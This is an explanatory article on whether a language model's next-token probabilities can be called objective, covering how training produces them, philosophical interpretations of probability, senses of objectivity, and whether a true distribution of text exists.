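# Can a language model's next-token probabilities be called objective?

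## What are next-token probabilities and how does training produce them?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a number between 0 and 1 for every item on a fixed list of possible continuations, and the numbers add up to 1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models. To produce an answer, the software picks one continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on a corpus, a very large body of text that people have collected, filtered and weighted.

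Whether these probabilities are objective matters in practice because researchers use them as data about language and some users treat them as a guide to what is true or likely. They can seem impartial because a mathematical procedure derives them from trillions of words, but they also depend on which words people put into the corpus, which makes them look more like the product of an editorial decision. Both descriptions refer to the same calculation, so this section starts by explaining it.

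### Text as a random process

Researchers assigned probabilities to text before computers could make good use of them. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948) studied how efficiently a telegraph or telephone line could carry messages. Efficiency depended on which messages the sender could choose and how frequent each was, not on what they meant. Shannon therefore described a source of text as a stochastic process, a mechanism that chooses symbols one after another with probabilities that depend on the symbols already chosen. He gave written English, German and Chinese as examples.

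Shannon then built imitations of English. Drawing letters with equal probability gave strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Drawing each word according to how often it follows the previous word gave a passage containing "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which reads almost like part of a sentence. Some of the frequencies came from published tables. For other imitations, Shannon found it simpler to open a book at random and copy from it, using the book as a sample of English.

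In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage from the text before it, and keep guessing until they were right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the first guess was correct 79 times. From such results he estimated that the entropy of ordinary literary English, or the average uncertainty about the next letter, is roughly one bit when the reader knows up to 100 preceding letters. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. He warned that the figures depend more on the type of text as the known stretch grows longer, and that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally harder to guess.

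The theory behind Shannon's guessing game assumed that a language has "a set of conditional probabilities", one for each letter after each possible beginning. Whether such a set exists for a whole language is disputed, but the assumption has carried over into current practice. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that training a large language model essentially optimises its performance at Shannon's game.

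### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

Modern models work with tokens instead of letters. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, and the full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and Scheibner and colleagues found that its tokens average 4.79 characters in a large collection of English web pages. The text so far is called the prefix, and a next-token probability is the probability the model gives to a particular token coming next after a particular prefix.

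A neural network first converts the prefix into a score, positive or negative, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 0.847 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.7 and 0.3. Adding the same amount to both scores would not change the probabilities. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token receives some probability after every prefix, even if it would be an absurd continuation.

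The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole texts. For a text of three tokens,

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂),

where the bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 after "The tea was", and gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "The tea was hot". The probability of the continuation "hot." is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The same rule extends to a text of any length, with a special end-of-text token marking where the text stops. It also runs backwards: anyone who knew the probability of every text could recover every next-token probability by division. As the mathematician Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts it, the two determine each other. Aboulalaâ adds that a high probability in this sense marks a text as typical and does not mark it as correct.

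Software that generates text often alters the model's probabilities before drawing a token. A common adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.60 and 0.40. Because such adjustments are made when the model is used, "next-token probability" here means the probability before any of them are applied.

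### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers join the documents of the corpus into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. At each position in a block, the model computes a probability distribution over the next token from the preceding tokens, and the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.605. The average loss over the corpus is the cross-entropy. The program then changes the model's billions of parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the average loss on a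 random batch of text, and repeats this many times.

Suppose a corpus contains the prefix "The tea was" ten times, followed by "hot" seven times and "cold" three times. A model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 and "cold" 0.3 has a loss of 0.357 nats whenever "hot" follows and 1.204 nats whenever "cold" follows. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.611 nats, and any other prediction would have a higher average loss.

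| Probabilities for "hot" and "cold" | Average loss in nats | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | infinite |

The last row is infinite because the corpus does contain "cold", and the negative logarithm grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

The pattern is general. Write p for the distribution in the data and q for the model's distribution after the same prefix. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the expected loss in two:

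−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. To see why, note that its negative is Σ p ln(q/p). Since ln x is at most x − 1, this sum is at most Σ p (q/p − 1), which is at most zero because p sums to 1 and q sums to no more than 1. The divergence is zero only when q and p are the same. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, and a model reaches it only by reproducing the distribution in its training data. In the tea example, the entropy is 0.611 nats, and the last column of the table gives the divergence.

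This outcome depends on the choice of penalty. A rule based only on whether the model's top guess was right would give a prediction of 0.51 and 0.49 the same score as 0.7 and 0.3, since "hot" comes first in both. The logarithmic penalty is what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the true frequencies are the unique best prediction. Aboulalaâ notes that, up to rescaling, it is the only such rule that depends solely on the probability assigned to what actually happened.

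The entropy sets a floor on a model's loss, and that floor is a property of the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) studied how fast the entropy falls as the prefix grows longer, using models trained on either short stories written by earlier language models or Wikipedia articles. The decline followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Three different network designs gave consistent exponents on the stories.

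Nobody can see the floor on the loss directly, except in invented examples. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that one cannot tell from the loss on a single word how much of it comes from real unpredictability and how much from the model's shortcomings.

The total loss weights the divergence after each prefix by how often that prefix occurs, so an error after a common phrase raises the loss more than an equally large error after a rare one.

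The phrase "the distribution in the data" is ambiguous. Aboulalaâ separates the unknown law of the language, the observed frequencies in the corpus, and the model's own distribution. Training compares the model with the corpus. We can conclude that a model that fits the corpus well also approximates the law of the language only if we treat the corpus as a random sample from that law. Aboulalaâ calls this idealisation rough because blocks from the same article depend on one another. Corielli (2026) stresses in *The Need for an External Observer* that a corpus holds texts people actually wrote. Each text shows a single continuation at each point, so the corpus contains no probabilities for the model to copy.

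Ten occurrences of "The tea was" give usable frequencies for the next token. Most longer prefixes have no such frequencies, because a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prefixes, and any corpus contains only a tiny fraction of them. For an unseen prefix, counting gives zero divided by zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form of an early remedy, which adds one to every count. This makes all tokens equally probable after an unseen prefix, which the corpus doesn't support. Neural networks instead place similar prefixes close together in their internal representations, so evidence about tea can carry over to a sentence about coffee, but the counts alone don't determine which prefixes are similar.

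### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models as extremely good predictive models of their training corpus. The assistants most people use have also been post-trained, which means developers have adjusted the parameters to make their responses in dialogue more helpful, more accurate and less harmful.

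Post-training changes what the probabilities are supposed to match. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) describe the usual steps. Developers first continue training with the same cross-entropy loss on a new collection of instructions and good responses, which need not resemble the original corpus. They then often train the model to maximise a reward that represents human preferences. Reward alone would favour a model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution, which makes the final probabilities a compromise between frequencies in the training text and human preferences.

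Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. Someone who wants the best chance of predicting a single toss correctly should always say "heads". An assistant that learns to answer this way will give "heads" a probability near 1, even if the coin lands heads in only 60% of tosses. A base model completing a sentence about the toss is instead trained to match how often such sentences in its corpus continue with "heads". The question of objectivity therefore concerns base models first, because their probabilities have a mathematically defined target, while an assistant's probabilities already incorporate somebody's view of what a good answer is.

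### A measurement of language or a summary of texts

Researchers who accept this mathematics still disagree about what a base model's probabilities are. Some treat them as a measurement of language. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as everything that people say and write, with frequency of use as its main organising principle. Under that definition, pretraining estimates language itself, and more text improves the estimate. Scheibner and colleagues lean the same way when they take results from four separate models to reflect the structure of language, although they leave open whether the differences they found between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. Others treat the probabilities as a summary of particular texts that somebody chose. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural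 Language* (2021) proposes the name "corpus model" for this reason. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare the models to "lossy JPEGs" of their corpora, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail, and expect them to be least accurate where the training data are thin. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* extends the comparison to market prices and government statistics, which also compress a complicated society into something manageable and lose part of it. The loss function by itself supports only the claim about the corpus, because p in the equation stands for whatever text the developers supplied. To call the result a measurement of language, one must also assume that this text represents the language fairly. That is a lot to assume under Borchmann's definition, which includes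 everything people say aloud, most of which nobody writes down.

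## What can it mean to call a probability objective?

A base model's next-token probabilities obey the mathematical rules of probability, but that doesn't make them objective. In the standard version of the rules, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. The softmax function guarantees that the model's token probabilities follow these rules. But quantities that have nothing to do with probability also follow them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). One example is the share of a country's land in each of its provinces. The rules also don't determine the starting probabilities.

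Some philosophers treat a probability as a feature of the physical world, some as the support that evidence gives to a claim, and some as a person's degree of confidence. Suppose a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 after "The tea was". Under each account, something different would make that number correct.

### Chances and frequencies

A physical chance does not depend on what anyone believes. A radium atom has a chance of about 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. The philosopher Karl Popper explained such chances as propensities, which are tendencies of a repeatable set-up to produce each outcome with a certain long-run frequency. Suppose a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 after "The tea was". For that probability to be a propensity, the situation of someone who has just written those words would need a tendency to produce "hot" in 70% of repetitions. It is hard to say what would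 count as a repetition, since the writer usually knows whether the tea was hot.

The philosopher David Lewis identified chances with the probabilities in whichever theory of the universe best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens. Carl Hoefer loosened this account so that everyday regularities, such as the punctuality of trains, can have chances even if no law of nature covers them. Word choice is more like train punctuality than radioactive decay, so Hoefer's account offers the best case for calling a next-token probability such as 0.7 a chance. However, Hoefer also wants the best system of probabilities to be simple enough for people to use, and a network with billions of parameters is too complex for that.

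If software draws tokens from the model's unadjusted probabilities, those probabilities automatically match the chance of each token being drawn. When the model gives "hot" a probability of 70%, the software will produce "hot" in about 70% of repeated draws. This is a fact about the program, and it would hold even if the model had learned nothing about tea or English.

Frequency theories identify probability with a proportion. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn counted actual cases, so if "hot" follows "The tea was" seven times out of ten in a corpus, the probability of "hot" after that prefix is exactly 0.7. This works badly for rare prefixes. A fair coin tossed only once lands heads in either 0% or 100% of its tosses. Similarly, when a prefix occurs only once, the token that followed it has frequency 1 and all others have frequency 0. Most long prefixes occur once or never, so by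 Venn's definition nearly all the intermediate probabilities a model assigns to the tokens after them would be wrong or meaningless.

Richard von Mises and others defined probability as the value a frequency would approach in an endless series. By this definition, if a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, that number would have to be the share of "hot" in an endless series of continuations. But any finite corpus is compatible with any such limit. The limit also depends on which texts belong in the series, which is called the reference class problem.

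### Probabilities that depend only on evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped to extend logic so that it would determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In one of his examples, each of three objects either has or lacks a certain property, so there are eight complete descriptions of the objects. Carnap gave equal probability to the four possible totals of objects with the property (three, two, one or none), and then divided each share equally among the descriptions with that total. The description in which all three have the property gets 1/4, and each of the three descriptions in which exactly two have it gets 1/12. Before any observation, the probability that the third object has the property is 1/2. Once we observe that the first object has it, the probability for the third rises to (1/4 + 1/12) ÷ 1/2, or 2/3.

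Carnap later generalised this method into a family of rules. If an outcome has occurred s₁ times in s trials and there are k possible outcomes, its probability on the next trial is

(s₁ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ is a positive number that controls how slowly the reasoner learns. For the tea example, s₁ is 7, s is 10, and k could be the 100,278 tokens of OLMo 2 1B's vocabulary. With λ = 1, the probability of "hot" is about 0.64. With λ = 10 it is 0.35. With λ = 100,278 the formula becomes the old remedy of adding one to every count, and the probability falls to about 0.00008. All these answers use the same ten observations. Logic does not select a value of λ, and the last figure would roughly double if the vocabulary were half as large. A next-token probability would count as logical only if there were a uniquely correct rule and a uniquely correct list of outcomes. Frank Ramsey, Carnap's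 predecessor and a critic of earlier logical theories, said he could not perceive any such relations between statements.

Objective Bayesians look to rationality instead of logic for the constraint on probabilities. A Bayesian starts from a prior and revises it as evidence arrives. *Probability, Logic and Objectivity* (2015) describes the pure objective view, in which a given body of knowledge permits only one degree of belief. Most Bayesians hold a less extreme view. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what one knows. If we knew only the vocabulary, each token would get a probability of about 0.00001. If we also knew that "hot" has a probability of 0.7, the other 100,277 tokens would share the remaining 0.3 equally. In Jon Williamson's more recent version, reasoners should likewise match their beliefs to their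 evidence and otherwise spread them as evenly as possible.

Spreading belief evenly gives different answers for different descriptions of the same problem. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability of a side under half a foot is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. Text has a similar ambiguity, since treating all letters as equally likely favours short words over long ones, while treating all tokens as equally likely does not. A next-token probability of 0.7 would be objective in this sense only if a rational reasoner with the corpus as evidence could assign no other value.

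Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, tries to avoid priors altogether. Kyburg compares probability with deduction, arguing that evidence determines probabilities just as premises determine what follows from them, regardless of the reasoner's interests. To find the probability that an individual case has some property, one lists the classes the case is known to belong to and takes the proportion with that property in the narrowest class for which there are statistics.

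Suppose "hot" follows 2% of all occurrences of "was" and 70% of occurrences of "The tea was". The second class lies inside the first, so the probability of "hot" after "The tea was" is 0.7. Now suppose we also know that the passage comes from a travel memoir, and that "hot" follows 5% of occurrences of "was" in travel memoirs. This third class neither contains the class of "The tea was" nor lies inside it, so the simplest version of the method gives no probability. Kyburg therefore allows intervals, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. A language model always produces a single number, so its output could be a probability in Kyburg's sense only where the known frequencies determine a single number.

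### Probability as confidence

For the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is always some person's degree of belief. If you regard 70 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar when the next word is "hot", then your probability for "hot" is 0.7. The main requirement is coherence, which means that nobody can use your prices to guarantee you a loss. Suppose you gave "hot" 0.6 and "cold" 0.3 but "hot or cold" only 0.8. Someone could sell you the two separate bets for 90 cents in total, buy the combined bet from you for 80 cents, and gain 10 cents whatever word came next. Subjective Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition also require people to revise their probabilities by conditioning on new evidence, but they require nothing more.

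A model's probabilities for texts are coherent because they are calculated from its next-token probabilities by the chain rule. De Finetti's definition also requires someone who would bet at prices matching those probabilities, though this need not be the model. The philosopher Haim Gaifman used the term "expert" for a source whose probabilities a person adopts on learning them, as many people do with a weather forecast. A reader who treated a model as an expert on the next word would adopt its probability of 0.7 for a word as their own subjective probability, but another reader could reasonably decline.

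Ramsey, who also treated probability as degree of belief, added a way to judge beliefs by their results. If someone habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, Ramsey argued, their best degree of belief is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This standard is close to what is now called calibration. It fits pretraining well, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus. But Ramsey meant the proportion among actual toadstools, and a base model learns from what people wrote about them.

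### Objective methods and objective people

People also call methods, researchers and institutions objective. *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2013) distinguishes eight senses of the word and groups them by the kind of process one has to examine.

When people interact with the physical world, a result is objective if they can reliably use it to do other things, as physicists use electrons in microscopes, or if independent methods converge on it, as when a birdwatcher recognises a species by both colour and song. In one person's reasoning, objectivity can mean refusing to let wishes replace evidence, excluding values altogether, or taking a balanced position among competing values. In a group, it can mean that a procedure gives the same result whoever carries it out, that competent observers agree without discussion, or that people reach agreement by criticising one another.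 Douglas argues that none of these senses guarantees any of the others. For instance, observers can agree because they share a bias, and a single person can find converging evidence without a group.

Every marker who uses the answer key to a multiple-choice test arrives at the same score. But somebody chose the questions and the pass mark, and Douglas concludes that fixed procedures like this remove individual judgement but leave in place the values of the people who designed them. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use the term "mechanical objectivity" for the related ideal of replacing a scientist's discretion with invariable routines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of the Nixon administration, which tied social security payments to the consumer-price index so that increases would be automatic and no longer depend on political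 bargaining. But the index is based on the controversial ethical assumption that whatever a consumer prefers is better for that consumer.

To meet the value-free ideal, scientists must do more than follow a fixed procedure. Defenders of the ideal distinguish cognitive values, such as accuracy and simplicity, from contextual values, which include moral, political and personal ones. They hold that scientists should keep contextual values out of gathering evidence and assessing theories as far as possible. Contextual values may still guide the choice of topic and the use of results. Some critics question whether scientists can fully meet this standard. They argue that accepting any hypothesis requires judging how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem known as inductive risk.

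The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses and can just assign probabilities to them. A base model appears to fit this description exactly, since it only assigns probabilities. Douglas answered Jeffrey that value judgements also enter earlier, when researchers design a study, classify their data and choose a statistical method. For a language model, this earlier work includes building the corpus.

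### Should statisticians stop using the word?

*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2015) proposes that statisticians avoid the words "objective" and "subjective" wherever possible. Gelman and Hennig complain that statisticians use these words to describe a method and judge it at the same time. Researchers who fear the label "subjective" may hide their choices or leave out relevant information. Gelman and Hennig recommend replacing objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. The journal version (Gelman and Hennig, 2017) adds stability to these virtues.

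An analysis can have virtues from both lists. Gelman and Hennig observe that a researcher's perspective typically first enters through the choice of data and of a family of models. In pretraining, these are the corpus and the design of the network. They also hold that a researcher who sets a tuning parameter to 2.5 should explain how that value serves the aims of the research, rather than rely on belief alone. By the same standard, a developer who takes 10% of the training text from scientific papers should be able to explain why.

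The philosopher Sprenger (2017) welcomes the proposal in *Comment on "Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics"* because openness about assumptions makes them easier to criticise. Other discussants are less hopeful. In *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, by Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), Christian Robert doubts that new terms would make things clearer for everyday users and does not regard consensus as a necessary virtue. He also calls the proposal far too idealistic, since most people who use statistics could not or would not list their assumptions, and nobody can disclose a choice they did not notice making. Gilles Celeux adds that transparency is hard to achieve in complex models because finding out how the results depend on the assumptions requires demanding analyses.

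Gelman and Hennig treat the Bayesian rule for learning from data as objective once the prior is clear. Jack Jewson objects that when every available model is only an approximation, this rule favours the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the process that produced the data. That divergence is based on a logarithmic penalty, which is severe when an outcome that was given a low probability occurs, so someone who cares more about common outcomes might prefer another penalty. The objection applies directly to language models because pretraining uses the same logarithmic penalty. When a network can't match its corpus exactly, the choice of penalty affects where its errors fall.

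Celeux's co-discussants regret that Gelman and Hennig discussed machine learning so briefly. They say that describing a statistical method as learning gives it an "appearance of objectivity."

### Five senses of "objective"

Robert's doubt about new vocabulary is a good reason to keep the familiar word, and Gelman and Hennig's complaint is a good reason to specify its meaning each time. Applied to a next-token probability, "objective" can mean five things:

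- **Matching the world.** Theories of chance and frequency require this, and it is close to Gelman and Hennig's correspondence to observable reality.
- **Fixed by the evidence alone.** Carnap, the objective Bayesians and Kyburg all wanted probabilities of this kind.
- **Agreed on by independent inquirers.** This combines Douglas's converging methods and agreeing observers with Gelman and Hennig's consensus.
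- **Recomputable by a public procedure.** This is the objectivity of the multiple-choice test, and it needs some of the transparency that Gelman and Hennig ask for.
- **Free of value judgements.** This is the value-free ideal, applied to a number and to the way people produced it.

Everyday numbers can have one of these properties without another.

| Number | Sense in which it is objective | Sense in which it is not |
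|---|---|---|
| A farmer's correct guess at the weight of a cow | It matches the world | Nobody else can recompute it |
| A probability of 1/3 for each of three doors, one of which hides a prize | The evidence fixes it | It matches no physical chance, because the prize is already behind one door |
| The width of the rising Moon compared with the Moon overhead, which observers separately judge to be greater than 1 | Independent inquirers agree on it | It does not match the world |
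| The consumer-price index | Anyone with the price data and the formula can recompute it | It contains value judgements |
| The roll of a die, offered as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature | It is free of value judgements | The evidence does not fix it |

A number can also have several of these properties at once. The figure of 324 metres for the Eiffel Tower's height matches the world, and different surveyors can measure the tower and agree on it. The figure still depends on conventions about units and instruments, so a number can depend on conventions and still be objective.

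### Recomputing a next-token probability

Recomputability is the easiest of the five to settle. Some models, such as OLMo 2 1B, have open weights, which means their developers have published the parameters. Anyone with a suitable computer can run such a model on a prefix and read off the probability of "hot". Two people who use the same files and prefix will get the same answer, apart from small rounding differences, whatever they believe.

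This is a real form of objectivity, since it lets a sceptic check a published figure without trusting whoever published it and prevents the person running the model from adjusting the result. But it is weak, because it concerns only the calculation. If a developer filled the network with random parameters and published the file, everyone could recompute its probabilities just as exactly, and they would be worthless as predictions. Everyone gets the same result because somebody settled the contents of the file beforehand, and the calculation does not remove the judgements people made in doing so.

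If a model's weights are closed, only the developer's staff can repeat the calculation, and everyone else depends on what the developer chooses to report. If a service returns only generated text, an outsider can estimate probabilities by submitting the same prompt many times. With 1,000 independent draws, the estimate for a token with probability 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.014. A token with probability 0.0001 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in those draws. The estimates also describe the probabilities after any temperature adjustment, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether the developer has since replaced the model.

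Open weights do not make up for an undisclosed corpus. Users can recompute 0.7 from the parameters, but they cannot trace how the training text led to those parameters. They cannot count how often "hot" followed "The tea was", find out which documents the developers removed, or retrain the model on a slightly different selection to see how much the number changes. Such retraining is the expensive analysis that Celeux thought transparency would require in complex models. Even if the corpus were published, only people with the training code and enough computing power could do it.

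## Is there a true distribution of text for a model to match?

A next-token probability can match the world only if there is a true probability for it to match. Many researchers write as though there is. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes a model given the prefix "The Earth revolves around the" as estimating P(next token | prefix), as if that probability already existed. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) contrast language models with "the true distribution over natural language strings".

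### Three distributions

Corielli argues that this way of speaking runs three different things together. What people write next depends on the text so far, but also on facts, goals, beliefs and other circumstances that may not appear in the text. Write x for the next token, c for the prefix and z for these circumstances. The situation-specific distribution is

p_full(x | c, z).

The text-only distribution averages over the circumstances, weighting each by its probability given the prefix:

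p_text(x | c) = Σ_z p_full(x | c, z) × p(z | c).

The distribution that the trained model holds is

p_θ(x | c),

where θ stands for the model's parameters.

Suppose two-thirds of the people who have just written "The tea was" are describing hot tea, and 95% of them write "hot" next. The rest are describing cold tea, and 20% of them also write "hot" next, perhaps as the start of "hot an hour ago". The text-only probability of "hot" is then 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.2, or 0.7. A model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 matches this text-only probability, although neither group of writers has a 70% chance of writing it.

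Better training can bring p_θ closer to p_text, but it can't bring p_θ to p_full unless the prefix reveals everything about the circumstances that affects the next token. Corielli calls such a prefix sufficient. Computer programming comes fairly close, because earlier code, tests and error messages put much of the relevant situation into the text, while everyday prose often leaves it out. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes a scene set in a bar, where a reader who sees only the last few words, and so doesn't know the setting, might expect "three course menu" to come next. One can model the setting's influence by letting the word "bar" affect words much later in the document, or by assuming that each document has a hidden context with its own next-word distribution.

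The situation-specific distribution depends on how much we include in the circumstances, z. If z covers only the temperature of the tea, the probability of "hot" is 0.95 for hot tea. If z also covers the writer's decision to write "hot", the probability is close to 1. It isn't obvious how much z should include for the distribution to count as the true one. The text-only distribution doesn't have this problem, but it is an average over texts, so we have to specify which texts.

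### From a corpus to a single law

To treat corpus frequencies as estimates of a single text-only distribution, we must assume that the process producing the text is stationary and ergodic, and that the corpus is representative of it.

A process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same as it goes on. Meister and colleagues say that researchers generally consider human language stationary, in the sense that the next word depends on the preceding words and not on its position in the text. But language also changes over the years, and Clark points out in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (2001) that a process in which words enter and leave the language is not stationary. Clark's example is "spam", which occurs 65 times in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus, collected in the late twentieth century. By 2001 people often used the word for unsolicited commercial email.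 The old frequency is correct for the corpus but a poor estimate for 2001, and an average of the two periods could be wrong for both. Clark considers stability a reasonable assumption for a child learning a language, because the language around the child changes little during those years. That reasoning doesn't apply to a training corpus that mixes old books with recent web pages.

Clark also mentions that many of the 65 occurrences come from a single article about spam. If the compilers had chosen a different article, the frequency would have been much lower. A bigger sample reduces the effect of such accidents, but whether it is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent. A pollster can sample from a register of voters, but there is no register of English texts, and it isn't clear how to count them. A newspaper article with a million readers could count once, as a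 piece of writing, or a million times, as something people read. These two ways of counting give different distributions, and neither represents English more truly than the other.

Ergodicity means that one sufficiently long sample reveals the statistics of the whole process. Clark gives an extreme example of a process without this property, which selects one sentence at the start and repeats it forever. A sentence selected with probability 0.001 has a frequency of 1 in one sequence out of a thousand and 0 in all the others, so watching any one sequence for longer doesn't reveal that probability. Real archives have a milder form of this problem, since a million pages of court judgments reveal little about how teenagers text their friends. Combining many kinds of document into one training stream produces stable overall frequencies, but these depend on how much of each kind the developers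 include.

Even when a single true distribution exists, it can be hard to estimate. *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) studies Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. Prediction error on the training sequence falls at the best possible rate as the number of tokens grows. Error on new sequences has an additional term related to mixing, which is how quickly the chain's starting point stops affecting its output. Text that stays on one subject for a long time mixes slowly, so a model probably learns less about other subjects from it than its token count suggests.

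### The reference class problem

John Venn, the frequency theorist, recognised that every case belongs to many sets. A fifty-year-old man with tuberculosis belongs to the class of fifty-year-old men and to the class of people with tuberculosis, which have different death rates. A prefix also belongs to many sets. "The spam was" might often continue with "fried" in cookbooks and with "filtered" in manuals for email administrators. The frequencies would differ again among all English texts, web pages, or texts written in 2026. All of these frequencies are facts, but the three words don't determine which one is the probability.

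The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, like Kyburg after him, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But whether a class has reliable statistics depends on how much data people have collected, so the recommended class can change as they collect more. If we ignore reliability and keep adding details about the author, the date and the occasion, the class will eventually contain only the text in question, and the actual next token will have a frequency of 1.

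The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that other theories of probability face the same problem. Someone who explains probabilities as physical tendencies must say which kind of set-up has the tendency, and someone who explains them as evidential support must say which evidence counts. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that an event can have a probability given some condition without having an unconditional one. Next-token probabilities are already conditional on the prefix, but they must also be conditional on a specified collection of texts. For example, "hot" has a definite probability of following "The tea was" in a passage drawn at random from a particular corpus, but no definite probability of following it in English until somebody specifies which English texts they mean.

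In practice, the choice of corpus matters less when the prefix is longer. A full page usually indicates the genre and approximate date, so two collections with different next-word probabilities after "The tea was" may have very similar ones after the whole page. But even a full page could often have come from several kinds of source, and the relative weight of each still depends on the corpus.

### Chomsky's objection

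The linguist Noam Chomsky went further. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, Chomsky (1969) called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion under any known interpretation. He was responding to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described a language as a complex of dispositions to speak. Chomsky took this to mean a set of probabilities for utterances in definable circumstances, and replied that there was no empirical way to show that he was more likely to produce a given English sentence than a given Japanese one. Clark quotes an earlier version of the objection, from 1966: if probability means relative frequency, the probability of almost any normal sentence shrinks towards zero as the corpus grows.

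Chomsky's point holds for whole sentences. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.1, the chain rule gives the sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰. We would expect to find it about 0.00000015 times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. We would almost certainly find no copies of it, or of a sentence a thousand times less probable, so we couldn't use counts to determine which was more probable.

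Language models can assign different probabilities to sentences that have never occurred, because they don't count whole sentences. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky claimed that any statistical model would rule out "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" on identical grounds, because neither had ever occurred, although only the first is grammatical. The computer scientist Peter Norvig describes two tests of this claim in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Fernando Pereira trained a model with word categories on newspaper text and found the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable. Norvig used a cruder model and books published from 1800 to 1954, so that they couldn't include Chomsky's example, and got a ratio of about 10,000. Both results refute Chomsky's claim, but they differ by a factor of 20, so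 they give little reason to believe that both models were measuring a single true ratio.

In *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, Hao (2025) argues that such tests miss Chomsky's broader point. On Hao's reading, Chomsky was attacking the idea that one can learn a language from whole-sentence frequencies without any method of generalising to new sentences. Every language model has such a method, so the two sides largely agree. Clark instead answers that many statisticians now treat probability as a degree of uncertainty and have techniques for handling sparse data. This makes sentence probabilities meaningful again, but a probability of 10⁻²⁰ then expresses the uncertainty of a reasoner with particular data and assumptions. There may be no distribution in the language itself for that reasoner to match.

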